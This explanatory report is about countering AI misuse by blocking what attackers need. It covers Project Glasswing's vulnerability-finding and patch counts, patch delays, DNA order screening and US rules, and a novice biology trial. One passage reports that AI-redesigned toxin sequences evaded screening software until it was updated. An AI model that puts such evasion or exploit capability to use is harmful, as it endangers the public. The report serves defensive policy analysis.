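Governments and companies can also block what an attacker needs instead of restricting the model. A hacker needs a weakness in the victim's systems, and someone who wants to make a dangerous virus often needs to buy DNA from a specialised company. Fixing the weakness or refusing the order works even when the attacker uses a self-hosted model, because neither requires monitoring conversations with the AI.

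### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The programme, Project Glasswing, started with 11 founding partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and 40 other organisations, according to Just Security. Anthropic also offered $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

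By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

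There is no public count of how many of the 10,000 the partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone. The public figures cover only open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which unpaid volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

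### How many flaws maintainers have fixed

The table combines the May figures with the November figures from Anthropic (2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
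| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reports still without one grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

VulnCheck's critique, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes, even fewer than Anthropic does. Only 15 of them were added between September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws. The counts differ because VulnCheck used only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public register, whereas Anthropic also counts patches that maintainers released without replying to the report. Anthropic's figure is probably more accurate, and VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic for attention. By either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

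VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be true, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

Checking the reports takes much longer than producing them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of them, including some that others had already reported. In October, Anthropic began offering maintainers a scanner and sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for everything, which left the maintainers to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who runs curl, a data-transfer program used in a vast number of devices, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds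 Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

Some volunteers have grown tired of handling security reports. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, paused its handling of them from 17 September to 6 October (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). No emergency came up during the pause, and September was still the foundation's busiest month so far for publishing flaws. Several maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down.

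Checking AI findings more carefully before reporting them seems to help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 private reports for six projects. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning project, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. It checks each flaw by hand, which Anthropic has too few people to do for tens of thousands.

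Companies can patch flaws faster in their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They did this with a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview.

### Patching against the capability lag

A patch protects a system only after it is installed. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch other flaws. The data came from February 2026 and covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

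Suppose Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in an open-source program on 7 April, the day Glasswing began, and Anthropic reported it at once. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. A slower maintainer might take 90 days, the time researchers customarily wait before publishing a flaw. The table adds Moody's 107 days to each of these times.

| | Quick maintainer | Slow maintainer |
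|---|---|---|
| Model finds the flaw | 7 April | 7 April |
| Maintainer releases a patch | 21 April | 6 July |
| Half of the affected organisations have installed it | 6 August | 21 October |
| Total time | 121 days | 197 days |

On 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing began, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which roughly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. Half of the organisations were safe three weeks before the release with the quick maintainer, but not until almost eight weeks after it with the slow one. AISI measured a capability lag of 4 to 7 months, or roughly 122 to 213 days, so the quick case only just fits within the shortest lag and the slow case needs one close to the longest.

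Both cases are optimistic for open-source software. They end when half of the organisations are still exposed, and they leave out the wait for someone to check the flaw, which has lasted months for many of Anthropic's findings. The two-week average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers fixed. A flaw that Mythos Preview found in July also had far less time left than one it found in April. But browsers and phones mostly update themselves, so their users are often safe within days.

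Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch, and developers of open-source software often discuss a fix in public before releasing it. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, so keeping a flaw secret until its official announcement protects people less than it used to, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Data from the security company Rapid7 in Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, show that when attackers exploit a flaw, they start within a week of its disclosure 71% of the time, so 107 days is very slow.

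The head start therefore helps most with writing patches. Installing them quickly is a separate problem that would remain even if the lag grew to a year.

### Systems nobody patches

Many attackers don't need new flaws. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, looked at 1,656 flaws that the US government lists as exploited in real attacks. For 47% of them, official confirmation of the attacks came more than a year after the flaw became public. This may still be consistent with Rapid7's figure, because Heaton included flaws from many years and measured the time until official confirmation, which may come long after the first attack. Attackers can also exploit new flaws quickly and keep using old ones that still work.

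Exploits for software flaws can keep working for a long time. Among 1,293 companies, between 86% and 97% of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). These figures exaggerate the neglect somewhat, because flaws fixed within a week soon drop out of the count. But they suggest that companies that don't fix a flaw in the first three months often leave it open for much longer.

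Some equipment will never get a patch. A hospital may depend on a scanner that its maker no longer supports, and replacing it could cost more than the hospital has. The hospital can still put the scanner on a separate network, require a second proof of identity at login and keep good logs. Anthropic recommends measures of this kind because they don't depend on any particular patch arriving in time. They also help against a criminal who gets in with a nurse's password rather than through a software flaw.

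### Defenders without early access

Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, most of which people would expect to have good security already. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* objects that attackers could download a nearly comparable model and use it unmonitored while most defenders still had no access to Mythos. Z.ai made a similar argument when it announced GLM-5.3.

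Anthropic has since widened access. In June it admitted about 150 more organisations that met its entry requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August it began scanning business customers' code with Mythos 5 and set up a $35 million fund for open-source security. Those customers receive the model's findings but can't use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

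A hospital or small company left out of Glasswing loses less than Saxe's argument suggests, because it mostly runs software that other people wrote and benefits when Microsoft or a curl volunteer fixes a flaw. It loses more if it relies on custom software, which nobody else will scan on its behalf. Since August, criminals have been able to scan that software with GLM-5.3, and so has the organisation itself if it has the servers and someone who understands the results.

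### How companies screen DNA orders

Biologists commonly order DNA online by sending the sequence they want to a company, which builds the molecule and mails it to them. A model on a home computer can explain a laboratory procedure, but it can't supply the materials. Leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data reduces what that model can explain, whereas a check on the order applies whichever model the customer used.

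A careful company uses software to compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If the software finds a close match, an expert looks at the order, because many such requests are harmless. A laboratory developing a vaccine, for example, may need part of a dangerous virus. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason for wanting the sequence.

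Not every DNA supplier screens its orders. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want policies to leave some doubt about which suppliers might let a dangerous order through, so that nobody can pick the one with the weakest screening.

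Laboratories can also buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. The owner then doesn't need to order DNA from an outside company, so the only check may be the one made on the buyer when the machine is sold, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

### A test with AI-redesigned toxins

Screening software, like hash matching for abuse images, can miss something new. Many toxins are proteins, and biologists now have AI tools that design new proteins. In Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, Eric Horvitz says he and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that someone could use these tools to change a toxin's sequence so much that the software no longer recognised it, while keeping its shape and perhaps its effect.

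*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that thousands of redesigned sequences got past the screening software. The team worked entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins. They then worked with the software's makers on an update, which went to DNA companies around the world before the paper came out. In a second test, the updated software caught 97% of the sequences the team considered most dangerous, according to GlobalSpec.

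The remaining 3% matter because someone who can generate thousands of designs may need only one to get through. But that person would not know which designs worked as toxins, and the team doesn't know either, because a protein that looks right on a computer may do nothing in reality. Testing them would take a laboratory and considerable skill.

This repair went much better than most of Glasswing's. Many DNA companies use the same few screening programs, so one update protected a large part of the industry, and the programs' makers wanted it. The update didn't address companies that don't screen orders.

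### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026 the US government made screening compulsory for part of the market. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders for sequences of 50 or more base pairs (the units of DNA's code). The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on the journal Science.

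Screening remains voluntary for buyers who don't receive federal money. An American start-up, for example, can still order DNA from a company that doesn't screen if it has no federal funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, urges Congress to close this gap and notes that draft legislation already exists.

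Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but thought some of its key terms were vague and that the 50-base threshold left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new DNA-making machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back older ones but does not require them to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to carry out much of the policy quickly, without enough extra money.

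Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make some checks compulsory. Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have a general screening requirement in force yet. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could lead foreign suppliers to screen anyway, because they will want to keep their American customers. That seems likely for large suppliers, which sell to universities everywhere. A small company with no federally funded customers would have little reason to change.

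### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

DNA screening matters less if people without training can't use the DNA once they have it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do this kind of lab work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to teach themselves five tasks that used harmless materials and resembled steps in making a virus from a known sequence.

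The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Four participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models may have helped a little. Of the people with AI, 69% managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most of the steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range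 from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

These results can't show what later models would do. Participants with AI access mainly had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the study ended. In one task the models often recommended the wrong sequences and chemicals, a kind of mistake developers have been working to reduce. People have also had more practice with AI since then, and 40% of the participants with AI access never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

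The trial also tested only beginners. A trained biologist might gain more than a beginner, because they can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether a novice could get dangerous DNA from a supplier.

If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in general ability, models as good as those in the trial have been available to download since early 2026. The trial is mildly reassuring about beginners using those models. Someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models to assess the risk from them.

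### Harms with no flaw to patch and no supplier to check

Screening DNA orders would not catch every attempt to make a dangerous pathogen. Gronvall notes that biologists can modify organisms in many ways without ordering long stretches of new DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural outbreak.

Most other misuse of AI does not depend on a supplier that could screen orders, as DNA suppliers can. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) divides the operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas, including influence operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud. Anthropic could disrupt them because the people behind them were using its hosted models.

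Banks can sometimes stop fraud, because the money usually passes through them. One of the banks in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. But a bank may not notice when a pensioner sends a few hundred pounds to someone she believes is her grandson, because she authorised the payment herself. Patching software would not help her either, because nothing is wrong with her computer.

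Harassment is even harder to defend against. A man who wants to torment a former partner can have a self-hosted model write hundreds of different messages, and he needs only an email account to send them. If she blocks him, he can open another account. The police may still be able to trace him through the accounts, but by then she will have read the messages.
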